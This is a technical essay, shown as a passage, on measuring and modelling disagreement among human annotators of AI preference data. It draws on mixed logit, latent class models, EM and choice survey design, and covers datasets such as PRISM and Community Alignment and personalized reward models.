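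Estimating τ for a single question takes a lot of data. According to the paper, if τ and α are both at least 0.2 away from their chosen thresholds, about 3,800 repeated pairs, 15,300 single picks and 240 judgements with a no-preference option are enough to tell with 95% probability whether they lie above or below them. These are worst-case bounds. The simulations needed far fewer, with 512 single picks per question and at most 64 of each richer kind, but the simulated annotators satisfied every assumption of the theory. For a real project, the sensible target is the average gap over many questions.

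### Letting annotators decline to choose

Repeated comparisons cannot distinguish an annotator who is torn from one who sees a tie, because both appear to choose at random, with a gap of zero. Adding a "no preference" button identifies α directly, but a single round of answers gives no information about τ. Asking the same person twice with the button available identifies all three numbers.

A single abstain button still combines annotators who find two answers equally good with those who can't compare them without knowing, for example, whether the user takes blood thinners. Only separate buttons can show how common each case is. The difference matters in practice because "it depends" indicates that the prompt lacks information, whereas a tie is evidence about the responses themselves. Repeated answers from each annotator also show whether people who abstain often have different preferences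 from everyone else when they do choose. If so, discarding their abstentions and keeping their remaining picks gives those preferences less weight in the reward.

Analysts don't have to discard ties, since statisticians have had models for them for decades. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the Rao-Kupper model of 1967 and the Davidson model of 1970. The Davidson model treats a tie as a third possible outcome, which is most likely when the two responses have equal utility. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds this model into DPO, so developers can train on ties too. The main risk is that tired annotators may use the tie button to skip hard questions. Hiding the button on a random subset of questions would show how much this happens.

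### Finding groups in unlinked comparisons

Most existing datasets have neither repeats nor ties. An analyst could still try to recover groups of annotators from them by fitting a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, and *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) establishes when this can work in principle. Suppose each group has its own score for each of n responses. After fixing one score per group by convention, the analyst must estimate 2(n − 1) scores and one group share from n(n − 1)/2 win rates. Four responses give six win rates for seven unknowns, so many different mixtures fit equally well. Five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

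Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to prove that, with five or more responses, the solution is unique apart from the labels of the groups, except for a set of mixtures that has zero probability of being drawn at random. This property is called generic identifiability. If people choose from sets of three, four responses are enough.

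One exception, familiar from the study of political disagreement, is a population split into two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences. Every comparison then splits evenly, whatever the number of responses. Approximate balance is more likely and nearly as bad. With a 52–48 split between opposed groups, every win rate lies between 48% and 52%, so distinguishing this population from one that is nearly indifferent would take an enormous number of comparisons. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

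Preference datasets also rarely have five responses to the same prompt. With two or three responses and separate scores for each response, adding prompts never helps, because every new prompt adds more unknowns than win rates. The analyst therefore has to assume that annotators' tastes depend on response features that recur across prompts, such as length or warmth.

### What a third response adds

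Opposed groups remain a problem even with shared features. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the people have taste weights β and the other half −β. If utility is a weighted sum of features, every comparison again splits evenly. One pick per person therefore cannot identify how tastes are distributed, even with infinitely many people.

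This happens because the logistic function σ is symmetric. σ(t) − 1/2 changes sign when t does, so a person with weights β exactly cancels a person with weights −β. Single comparisons therefore depend only on how many more people hold each set of weights than hold its opposite. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) avoids the cancellation by assuming that no two people have opposite weights, for instance because everyone prefers a lower price. For annotators, the corresponding assumption might be that nobody prefers an inaccurate answer. The paper's identification argument also requires the features to range over all possible values, which the features of responses to a prompt never will.

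Asking annotators to choose one response from three can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose three responses are identical except for their warmth, which is −1, 0 and 1, and half the annotators have a taste weight of 2 for warmth while the other half have −2. Annotators split evenly on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about warmth. When they choose from all three, only 12% pick the middle response, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

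A short expansion shows where the extra information comes from. Let one response out of K have a small amount t of some feature, while the others have none, and let p = 1/K. Its share of the choices is approximately

p + p(1 − p) · (average β) · t + ½ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · (average β²) · t²

With two responses, p is one half, so the last term is zero and the spread of tastes has no effect at this order. With three, the term is (average β²) · t²/27. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved the general result for mixed logit without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of tastes. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for annotators, the theorem has four conditions:

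- Each person chooses from at least three responses.
- Features vary in every direction around a common point.
- The prompts and responses people see are unrelated to their tastes.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough that the moments of the distribution determine it.

The features don't need to vary much, but they can't always vary together. If longer responses are always warmer, no number of choices will distinguish a taste for length from a taste for warmth. The condition about tastes fails whenever annotators write their own prompts, because what people ask about depends on who they are.

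The subtitle of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper refers to the "necessity" of ternary preferences, and the abstract extends the negative result to any finite number of comparisons per person. However, the proof covers only one comparison per person, and its counterexample fails with two linked comparisons. People with strong tastes in either direction give the same answer twice, while people with no preference do so only half the time. An expansion like the one above suggests that two linked comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution under otherwise similar conditions. Repeated comparisons and triples are therefore alternatives, and triples matter most when each person answers only once, as visitors to a public website might.

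The paper's experiment tested that situation with simulated annotators of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice between phrases. The method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a policy for each type.

| Accuracy at predicting preferences | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary DPO model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
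| EM-DPO, choices from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Triples improved the results for the opposed types, but these were still far worse than when the types were known. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since choosing one of three responses shows that it is preferred to both of the others. Real annotators may also choose among three responses in ways that no logit model allows.

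Even under ideal conditions, estimates of the full distribution of tastes improve slowly as data are added. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that mixed logit data identify the distribution's quantiles only irregularly, so no well-behaved estimator achieves the usual rate, where quadrupling the data halves the error. Collecting several choices from each person is more promising. With enough varied comparisons, an analyst can estimate each person's taste weights separately, but this takes at least as many comparisons per person as there are weights, and a reward model's last layer can have thousands. The approach is therefore realistic only if people differ along a few dimensions.

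### How transport and marketing researchers design choice surveys

Transport researchers faced the problem of correlated features early. On real roads, faster routes often cost more, so researchers may not be able to tell from observed trips how travellers trade time against money. In a stated-choice survey, the researcher invents the options, so one task might offer a 30-minute trip for $4 and a 45-minute trip for $2, and the next might make the faster trip cheaper. Each respondent usually completes several such tasks, often around ten, and the researcher records which answers came from the same person. Many surveys also let respondents choose none of the alternatives, which serves a similar purpose to a no-preference button.

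The number of possible tasks grows quickly. Five attributes with four levels each define 1,024 options and more than half a million pairs. Researchers traditionally use an orthogonal design, a small subset in which the attributes are uncorrelated. They often divide this subset into blocks and randomly assign one to each respondent.

An efficient design goes further and chooses the tasks expected to give the most precise estimates. In a logit, a comparison with feature difference X contributes information

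p(1 − p) XXᵀ

about the taste weights, where p is the probability of picking the first option. The inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimates, and the most common criterion, D-efficiency, minimises its determinant. If there is only one feature, the most informative comparison is one that the better option wins 92% of the time. A comparison that splits 62–38 gives less than a seventh as much information, because the options hardly differ. A comparison that nobody gets wrong is equally useless.

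The calculation requires taste weights before the survey has estimated them, so researchers take provisional values from a pilot or earlier studies and often average the criterion over a range of values. Averaging matters more when people's tastes differ, because a feature difference that is ideal for a person with weak tastes makes the choice too obvious for a person with strong ones. A good design for a varied population includes both small and large differences.

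### Which parts work for text

Linked answers, repeats, random assignment and no-preference buttons transfer directly, because they don't depend on what the options are. Varying features independently is harder. A survey designer can change a fare without changing the travel time, but the full-page ibuprofen answer differs from the short one in length, detail, warnings and probably tone.

Developers can separate some of these by rewriting answers. A language model could produce four versions of the ibuprofen answer, short and long, each with and without a warning about blood thinners. Comparisons among the four would separate a taste for length from a taste for warnings. Rewriting is imprecise, because adding a warning also makes an answer longer, and a page with every warning removed may read as padding. Separate raters should therefore check what each rewrite changed. Rewriting also can't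 produce some combinations, such as a thorough answer in five words.

Rewrites also cover only the features someone thought to vary. In a travel survey, the table of attributes contains everything the respondent knows about the options, but any paragraph has qualities nobody has named. Rewrites should therefore supplement ordinary model responses, and annotators should not be able to tell which are which. The rewrite also should not always be the better version, because a logit model is suspect when every preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one.

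Developers can use a weaker form of efficient design by selecting pairs with informative differences using a preliminary reward model. This is better than sampling two near-identical responses from the same model. But the preliminary model reflects the average annotator, and the selection changes how often each response appears, which can change a pooled ranking. Developers can set aside a random subset of pairs before any selection as an unaffected benchmark.

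### What public datasets contain

Three well-known public datasets differ in which of these questions they can answer.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifiers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Form of judgement | Pick one of two | Score up to four opening responses, then pairs | Pick one of four |
| Many people judge the same responses | No | Rarely | For a subset of prompts |
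| Same person asked twice by design | No | No | No |
| Ties | No | Equal scores | No |

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in 2022, consists of pairs of conversations, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Analysts can use it for little beyond fitting a pooled reward model, because they cannot link two judgements by the same person or compare two people's judgements of the same pair.

PRISM, from 2024, links the judgements of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to surveys about their backgrounds and values. Participants scored responses from 1 to 100, so the data contain near-ties as well as exact ties, although people may use the scale differently. Participants also wrote their own prompts in conversation, which makes the prompts realistic but dependent on the participants' tastes, violating a condition of the mixed logit theorem. It also means that two people rarely judged the same text.

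Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, comes closest to a choice survey. It contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. Ordinary sampling had produced responses too similar to reveal differences in values, so Meta generated deliberately varied sets of four. Choices from four satisfy the condition that pairs fail, and because several annotators answered the same question, an analyst can measure how much they disagree on it. But annotators did not answer the same question twice, so separating lasting disagreement from noise depends on a model of how each person's choices on different prompts are related.

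### A minimal design and its cost

A developer planning an ordinary dataset can get most of these benefits with modest changes. Suppose 400 annotators each make 50 comparisons, at two minutes per comparison and $20 an hour. The 20,000 comparisons would cost about $13,300 in wages.

1. Give each annotator a pseudonymous identifier, assign questions at random and randomise the order of the responses. This takes no annotator time. Shirali and colleagues find that even minimal information about annotators improves on anonymous data when the aim is a policy with high average utility.
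2. Add buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", and hide them on a random tenth of questions. This also costs almost nothing.
3. Choose 200 questions at random and have ten annotators judge each one, which uses five of each person's 50 comparisons. A few days later, ask everyone the same five again with the responses swapped. The 2,000 repeats add about $1,300.
4. Show three responses instead of two in another five tasks per person, and ask for the best. At an extra minute each, this adds about $700.

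The total is about $2,000, or 15% of the original budget. This doesn't include the loss of variety in the data, since the shared questions replace 2,000 different pairs with 200. If the budget can't cover everything, the triples should be cut first, because the repeats already show how much of the disagreement lasts.

If the figures are close to the worked example's 0.50 and 0.18, 2,000 repeats would estimate the average gap to within two or three percentage points. Comparing every pair of annotators on each shared question and averaging the results avoids the downward bias that comes from squaring an average of only ten picks. Where annotators have the no-preference buttons, the analyst should use the covariance between scores, because the simple disagreement formula applies only to forced picks. Ten annotators are too few to estimate the gap for a single question, but averaging over a group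 of 50 questions, such as those about medicine, would estimate it to within about five percentage points.

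## Modelling differences in taste

When a dataset records who made each choice, an analyst can estimate how tastes vary instead of giving everyone the same weights. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, identify mixed logit and the latent class model as the two main ways of doing this in health economics. Mixed logit usually spreads taste weights over a continuous distribution, while the latent class model divides people into a few groups. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, treat the latent class model as a mixed logit whose taste distribution has only a few points, and both models use the same likelihood.

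### The likelihood of one annotator's choices

Mixed logit assumes that each annotator has stable taste weights β, which come from a population distribution f(β | θ). The analyst wants to estimate θ, which might be the mean and covariance of the weights. Given β, the annotator's choices follow an ordinary logit with λ at 1, so the probability of everything annotator n chose is a product over tasks t:

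Lₙ(β) = Πₜ P(choice of n in task t | β)

The analyst doesn't know β and therefore averages over the population:

Pₙ(θ) = average of Lₙ(β) over β drawn from f(β | θ)

This average rarely has a closed formula when the distribution is continuous, so computers approximate it by simulation:

1. Start with a guess at θ and draw, say, 500 sets of taste weights from f(β | θ).
2. For each draw, calculate the logit probability of each choice the annotator made, and multiply these probabilities together.
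3. Average the 500 products.
4. Take the logarithm, and add up the logarithms over all annotators.
5. Change θ to raise the total, and repeat until it stops rising.

The number of draws matters because the logarithm of a noisy average is biased downward, even when the average itself is unbiased. This bias shrinks as the number of draws grows. Economists had the model long before they could run this procedure on data from individual people. According to *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Bhat, Eluru and Copperman), the first applications, in 1980, needed only one average for a whole market, and the first studies to give many weights their own distributions at once date from 1996.

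The multiplication has to come before the averaging. Suppose half the annotators pick the more detailed of two responses with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.3. The chance that a random annotator picks the detailed response in four tasks out of four is

(0.8⁴ + 0.3⁴)/2 ≈ 0.21

Averaging the choice probabilities across annotators before multiplying would give 0.55⁴, or about 0.09. That would be correct if a new annotator made each choice, but here the same person made all four. Averaging first discards the links between that person's choices, so the analyst learns no more than they would from anonymous comparisons.

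### What the approximation theorem promises

McFadden and Train are usually cited for the claim that mixed logit can represent anything. Their theorem covers random utility models in which utility is a continuous function of the characteristics of the options and the people, and ties have probability zero. For any such model and any positive tolerance, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the model's for every menu up to a fixed size. The proof approximates utility by a polynomial, lets its coefficients vary across people, and adds a little Gumbel noise to make the result a mixed logit.

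The polynomial in the theorem lets the analyst choose new features as well as a distribution of tastes, but the theorem does not specify which features, how many, or what distribution. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, calls it "an existence proof only". McFadden and Train also warn that the data may not identify the approximating model. The theorem does not cover choosers who violate random utility, such as an annotator whose preference between two responses changes when a third appears.

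*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that the preferences a model can fit depend heavily on its features. Suppose a model lets annotators differ only in their taste for length, though it may also give each answer a bonus that all annotators share. A prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and half the annotators rank the medium answer first while the other half rank it last. No distribution of tastes for length comes close to fitting these rankings. If the medium answer is halfway between the others in length, its utility minus the average utility of the other two is the same for every annotator, because the taste for length cancels. To fit the rankings, this difference would have to be large and positive for half the annotators and large and negative for the rest.

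Adding length squared as a second feature solves the problem. In general, a model of J fixed options can approximate every possible mixture of rankings across menus only if tastes vary on at least J − 1 features. In the paper's DVD sales example, with four products and two features, a linear mixed logit cannot closely approximate half of the possible rankings.

### Choosing a distribution

Most applications use a normal distribution, which is convenient but always implies that some people have the opposite taste from the majority. Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, applied mixed logit to households choosing appliances under rebate and loan programmes. Their conference paper on such programmes, *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, uses 6,081 survey choices between refrigerators by 401 customers of a Californian electricity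 company. Customers would pay $2.46 on average for a refrigerator that saved a dollar a year, with a standard deviation of $1.81. Taken literally, this means about 9% would pay to avoid saving money. Revelt and Train thought some customers might distrust the company's claims, but acknowledged that the normal distribution would produce this result even if no such customers existed.

The problem is worse in Train's study of alternative-fuel cars. The weight on purchase price has a mean of −4.25 and a standard deviation of 5.04, so the fitted distribution implies that 20% of buyers prefer to pay more. For some qualities, though, an analyst wants a distribution that allows both positive and negative weights. In William Greene's lecture slides on mixed logit, estimates from a survey about electricity suppliers imply that 10% of customers dislike their local company, which is plausible. Annotators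 probably differ in this way over warmth, which some like and others dislike, but a taste for inaccuracy is as implausible as a taste for high prices.

A lognormal distribution keeps every weight on the same side of zero, but its long tail gives a few people enormous weights, which can dominate an average of utilities. It also fitted Train's data considerably worse than the normal did. Triangular distributions avoid both the wrong signs and the long tail, but their shape is rigid. A discrete distribution assumes no shape, but requires a full set of weights for every point.

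The analyst also has to decide whether weights may be correlated. Independent weights rule out patterns like the earlier one, in which the annotators who cared most about accuracy also disliked warmth. Train found significant correlations among car buyers' weights, and buyers who cared about fuel costs tended to care about purchase price too. But allowing correlations adds many parameters. With K features, independent normal weights need K variances, while fully correlated ones need K(K + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 136 for 16 features.

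### Updating on one annotator's choices

The population distribution also helps to work out the tastes of a particular person. Return to the two equal classes that pick the detailed response with probability 0.8 and 0.3, and suppose an annotator picks it in three tasks out of four. In a given order, those choices have probability

- 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 for a member of the first class;
- 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189 for a member of the second.

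Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the annotator a probability of 0.1024/(0.1024 + 0.0189), or 0.84, of belonging to the first. The predicted probability that they pick the detailed response next time is therefore 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3, or 0.72. It would be 0.55 for a new annotator, and 0.75 if based only on this annotator's own record.

With a continuous distribution the calculation is the same, except that each draw of β takes the place of a class. The analyst averages the draws, weighting each by the probability it gives to the annotator's choices. The result estimates the average β among people who would make the same choices in the same tasks. These people may still differ a good deal, and Greene stresses that the result is not an estimate of this annotator's own β.

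How much they differ depends on how many choices there are. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) simulated customers who chose among three options and differed in two taste weights, each with a standard deviation of 1. The simulation used the true population distribution, so all the error came from limited information about each person.

| Choices per person | Average error in a taste weight |
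|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.25 |

Ten choices remove almost half the error, and the next forty remove about half of what is left. In the same paper's survey of electricity customers, who made 8 to 12 choices each, using a customer's earlier choices made predictions of the last one far more accurate. Analysts can also use the individual estimates to check the model. The average of all customers' conditional distributions should match the population distribution, and a mismatch suggests that the analyst assumed the wrong distribution, used too few draws or people, or stopped at a local maximum.

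### Latent classes and the EM algorithm

So far the two classes and their probabilities have been given. To estimate them, Train uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing who belongs to which class and refitting the classes:

1. Choose starting values for each class's share and taste weights.
2. Calculate each person's probability of belonging to each class by Bayes' rule, using all of that person's choices.
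3. Set each class's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Fit one ordinary logit per class to everybody's choices, weighting each person by the probability of belonging to that class.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

In a small example, four annotators pick the detailed response in 4, 3, 1 and 0 of their four tasks. The two classes start with equal shares, and their probabilities of picking the detailed response start at 0.8 and 0.3. Step 2 then gives the annotators probabilities of 0.98, 0.84, 0.06 and 0.01 of belonging to the first class. Step 3 changes the first class's share from 50% to 47%. In step 4, the weighted frequency of detailed picks becomes 0.86 in the first class and 0.18 in the second, which are further apart than the starting probabilities. The next round starts from these updated values.

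Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can converge to a local maximum, so analysts run it from several starting points. The classes must start with different weights, because identical classes would receive identical updates in every round. Train got different starting weights by splitting the sample arbitrarily and fitting a logit to each part. The method needs only software that can fit a weighted logit, and in 2008 a model with 20 classes took less than half an hour on an ordinary computer.

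The tastes of individual classes are hard to estimate precisely. In Train's model with eight classes, the first class's weight on purchase price was −2.4 with a standard error of 7.0, while the average weight over all classes was −3.7 with a standard error of 0.5. Part of the difference in standard errors arises because resampling the data can change which class is labelled first. Still, a developer should have less confidence in a finding that one class of annotators hates warnings than in the estimated average taste for warnings.

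### Hierarchical Bayes

Many marketing researchers estimate mixed logit by hierarchical Bayes instead of maximum likelihood. They put a prior on the population's mean and covariance, treat each person's weights as further unknowns, and draw from the joint posterior in a cycle:

1. Given the current population mean and covariance, draw new weights for each person that balance the population distribution against that person's choices.
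2. Given everyone's weights, draw a new population mean.
3. Given the weights and the mean, draw a new covariance.

After a warm-up period, the analyst keeps the draws and averages them. The cycle avoids maximising a simulated likelihood and also produces weights for each individual. The model of behaviour is unchanged, and with many people the two methods usually give similar answers. With few people and a large covariance, the prior has more influence, which stabilises the estimates but also makes them depend partly on the analyst's assumptions.

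### Which distribution fits best

Train's car study allows a direct comparison. Its 508 respondents ranked three cars in each of up to ten tasks. The usual criterion for comparing models is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 7 | −7,885 | 15,813 |
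| Independent normal weights | 14 | −6,318 | 12,723 |
| 8 latent classes | 63 | −6,254 | 12,900 |
| 25 latent classes | 199 | −5,991 | 13,221 |

Train did not report a BIC for the normal model, but the same formula gives 12,723, which is better than the BIC for any number of classes he tried. Under the Akaike criterion, which penalises parameters less, the model with 25 classes is best. Either way, which distribution is chosen matters much less than letting tastes vary at all.

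The pooled logit would still have ranked cars for the average buyer about as well as the mixed logit did. Its seven weights are all between 55% and 63% of the corresponding averages in the normal model, so the shrinkage that Cramer described is nearly uniform here. But the survey used an efficient design with deliberately varied attributes, which preference datasets don't have, so the shrinkage in a pooled reward model may be less uniform.

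In *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, Keane and Wasi (2016) compared six models on two surveys about pizza delivery. Besides the models discussed so far, they tried a mixture of two or three normal distributions, a logit in which people differ only in scale, and the generalised multinomial logit, which adds differences in scale to normally distributed tastes.

| BIC | 178 people, 16 choices each, 8 attributes | 328 people, 32 choices each, 16 attributes |
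|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 3,378 | 13,641 |
| Scale differences only | 3,233 | 13,372 |
| Latent classes | 3,115 | 12,118 |
| Normal weights | 2,933 | 12,081 |
| Generalised multinomial logit | 2,886 | 11,639 |
| Mixture of normals | 2,919 | 11,527 |

Keane and Wasi traced the normal model's weakness to particular people. In the larger survey, 113 of the 328 respondents decided every task on a single attribute. For example, 27 always took the cheaper pizza and 24 the one with fresh ingredients. Another 31 seemed to choose at random. These 144 people account for 91% of the generalised model's advantage over the normal one, and for more than all of the advantage of the mixture of normals. A normal distribution pulls the estimated weights of extreme people towards the middle, and it almost never produces someone whose weights are all near zero. Anyone who has managed annotators should recognise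 both types, since some annotators always pick the longer response and others click at random.

A third dataset covers real purchases of frozen pizza by 129 households. The mixture of normals had a BIC more than 200 points better than the next best model, and allowing for differences in scale added little. Most households disliked vegetarian pizza but a minority preferred it, and only the mixture captured both groups. The latent class model again fitted worse than the model with normal weights.

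*Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compared models on ten datasets and found no overall winner. In one version, the generalised model had the best BIC in four datasets, the mixture of normals in three and the scale-only model in three. The two most popular choices, normal weights and latent classes, never came first. Marketing researchers like latent classes because they are easy to describe, and reward researchers have adopted them for much the same reason. The evidence suggests, however, that tastes usually vary within groups as well as between them.

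### Reward models for groups of annotators

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) fits a latent class model with a neural network for each class. Its version of EM assigns each annotator to the class whose reward model best explains their choices, then retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it. An annotator with an 84% chance of belonging to the first class therefore counts as a full member. In the example with four annotators, this would put the two classes at 0.88 and 0.13 after one round, compared with 0.86 and 0.18 under standard EM. Hard assignment exaggerates the difference between classes because it treats chance variation in a person's choices as evidence of taste, especially when people make few choices.

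The resulting policy, trained to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, raised average win rates by more than 16% over standard RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups. The researchers constructed the groups to have clearly opposed preferences, which is the easiest case for a latent class model. The gain also reflects both the new reward models and the new policy objective.

EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, is closer to the original econometric method because it keeps the membership probabilities and uses them to weight each annotator's comparisons. Its modest results with one choice per person are expected, since step 2 of the algorithm then has almost no information to use.

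### Reward models for individuals

Other researchers let every annotator differ, but only along a few dimensions. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park et al., 2024) gives each annotator a separate set of weights on shared features, which the model learns from everyone's data. An econometrician would call this a panel logit with individual taste weights. It differs from a mixed logit because it estimates each person's weights directly instead of assuming a distribution for them. The paper also has a version that clusters annotators. Its main results are theoretical bounds on how many comparisons the methods need. They show that sharing features reduces the error from having few comparisons per person, but introduces bias if people differ in ways the features don't capture.

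*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea. It models a user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions, and about ten answers from a new user are enough to estimate the weights. Human judges preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. *LoRe* (Bose and colleagues, 2025) also combines base rewards, but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. This places every user between a few extreme types, and the model cannot represent a taste opposite to one of those types unless another base reward supplies it.

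Econometricians have arrived at similar structures in a different way. Keane and Wasi's normal model could have used 136 variances and covariances for the frozen pizza data, but a version with a single common factor had a better BIC, with only 32 parameters in total, including means. So it is reasonable to expect a few dimensions to capture much of the variation among annotators. However, the condition in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* implies that a model in which people differ along two dimensions cannot represent every pattern of disagreement about four responses to the same prompt. This restriction hardly matters for predicting choices between two responses, but it could matter when a developer uses the model to pick the best of many.

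Poddar and colleagues (2024) come closest to a full mixed logit, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They describe each user by a short vector z with a normal prior, and a neural network computes the reward from the response and z together. Tastes can therefore enter in more complicated ways than as weights in a sum. Averaging over z by simulation would be slow, so a second network, the encoder, reads some of the user's past comparisons and returns a distribution q for that user's z. Training then maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

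ln P(choices) ≥ average over z from q of ln P(choices | z) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The gap between the two sides is the divergence between q and the distribution given by Bayes' rule. If the encoder were perfect, the bound would equal the mixed logit likelihood, and the encoder would return the equivalent of 0.84 for the annotator with three detailed picks in four. In practice the encoder returns an approximation, but it needs only one pass through a network for a new user, whereas Revelt and Train's method reweights thousands of draws. The researchers found that their method gave more accurate rewards than a pooled model on language datasets they had built to contain users with conflicting preferences.

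All these methods allow tastes to differ between people, but they treat the size of a fitted reward as a measure of preference strength. A careless annotator can therefore look like one with weak preferences. MixDPO, a 2026 method, lets preference strength vary instead.

### Thousands of features without names

Econometricians developed mixed logit for surveys with about a dozen named attributes. A full covariance matrix of taste weights would have 8.4 million distinct entries for the 4,096 unnamed features of the LLaMA model mentioned earlier.

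Assuming independent weights would remove nearly all of them, but the assumption means little when the features are coordinates of a hidden representation. A survey designer can ask whether a taste for low fuel costs is independent of a taste for long range, but hidden coordinates are arbitrary. An analyst can replace them with combinations of one another and adjust the weights to leave every reward unchanged, and weights that were independent before will generally be correlated afterwards. The arbitrary coordinates also rule out lognormal weights, which are always positive, because nobody knows which sign a hidden coordinate should have. And unless the developer freezes the representation, the features change while the analyst is estimating how tastes for them vary.

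Developers can avoid most of this by letting tastes vary only over features they can name. They could score each response for length, warmth, caution and a few other qualities, and give each annotator the utility

V = aₙ · r(x, y) + bₙ · f(x, y)

where r is a pooled reward model, f contains the named scores, and the weights aₙ and bₙ vary across annotators. This is a mixed logit with perhaps six features, well within the range of standard software. The weight on r lets the model correct the overall shrinkage of the pooled fit. The developer should train r on different comparisons from those used to estimate the weights, because a reward model looks more accurate on its own training data than it is. The price is that any disagreement outside the named features remains invisible, so the approach works best alongside a learned low-dimensional model that might reveal what the list has missed.

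### Few labels per annotator

The conditions in Revelt and Train's simulation were favourable for estimating each person's weights. People differed in only two weights, the options varied independently, and the population distribution was known exactly. Even so, the estimates had an average error of 0.45 standard deviations after ten choices per person. Estimates might not be much more accurate for an annotator who makes 50 pairwise comparisons and differs from others in six weights.

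When choices are few, the estimate for each person stays near the population average. This is sensible for prediction and does no harm to annotators with typical tastes, but those with unusual tastes will look ordinary until they have made enough choices to show otherwise. Personalisation therefore helps last the people who need it most. Direct estimates of individual weights, as in Park and colleagues' method, have the opposite fault of fitting noise as if it were taste. A person who picked the detailed response all four times would get an infinite taste for detail unless the estimate was constrained.

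A chatbot's users have usually provided no labels. A mixed logit can still predict how a random new user would choose by averaging choice probabilities over the population, but it can't identify that user's own tastes.

### Sensitivity to the assumed distribution

How much the shape of the taste distribution matters depends on what a developer wants to estimate. In Train's car study, the model with 25 classes, which assumed no particular shape, gave similar means and standard deviations to the model with normal weights, which assumed a bell curve. That is some reassurance for a developer who wants only the average taste. Estimates of the share of people with a given taste are much less reliable, as with the doubtful finding that 20% of buyers like high prices.

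Flexible methods reduce the dependence on assumptions but don't remove it. Train also tried fixing a large grid of possible taste weights in advance and estimating only how common each one was. This is fast, because the computer calculates each logit probability just once, but the average weights depended heavily on how far the grid extended. *A Conditional Gradient Approach for Nonparametric Estimation of Mixing Distributions* also avoids assuming a shape, by treating estimation as a convex optimisation problem. But it can't recover information that the choices don't contain. People with very strong tastes choose the same way almost every time, so their choices barely distinguish a weight of 5 from a weight of 10, and the estimate depends on the assumed tail. In an average of utilities, that difference could change which response ranks first. A developer who plans to use average utility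 should therefore fit at least two distributions with different tails, and treat any ranking that changes between them as unresolved.

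## Estimating the average ranking without modelling how people differ

A developer who only wants to know which of two responses has the higher average utility may not need to estimate the whole distribution of tastes, including the tails, where estimates are doubtful. But Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't in general identify the average ranking, even with only two types of user. Estimating that ranking without the full distribution therefore requires either an assumption about tastes or extra information about annotators.

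### Counting wrong predictions

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues relies on an assumption. The standard fit minimises cross-entropy, the negative of the logit's log-likelihood, so a confident wrong prediction costs more than a hesitant one. The sign estimator minimises 0-1 loss, which charges one for every comparison in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and nothing otherwise. This is equivalent to choosing the reward r that maximises

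average over comparisons of c · sign(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where c is +1 if the annotator picked the first response and −1 if the annotator picked the second.

The assumption is that tastes are symmetric around their average. For a given pair, let D be the average utility of the first response minus that of the second, and let e be one person's departure from that average. With λ at 1, the first response's share of the choices is g(D), where

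g(t) = average over people of σ(t + e)

Symmetry means that a departure of e is as common as one of −e. Since σ(−e) = 1 − σ(e), the average of σ(e) equals one minus itself, so g(0) is one half. Because σ always increases, so does g. The first response therefore wins a majority when D is positive and loses when D is negative.

Average utility never contradicts the majority, and a reward that does so on any pair mispredicts more choices than necessary. So no reward has a lower 0-1 loss than average utility, and any reward with the same loss must rank the compared responses in the same order. Normally distributed taste weights satisfy the assumption whatever their correlations, including correlations that would distort a pooled logit's estimates.

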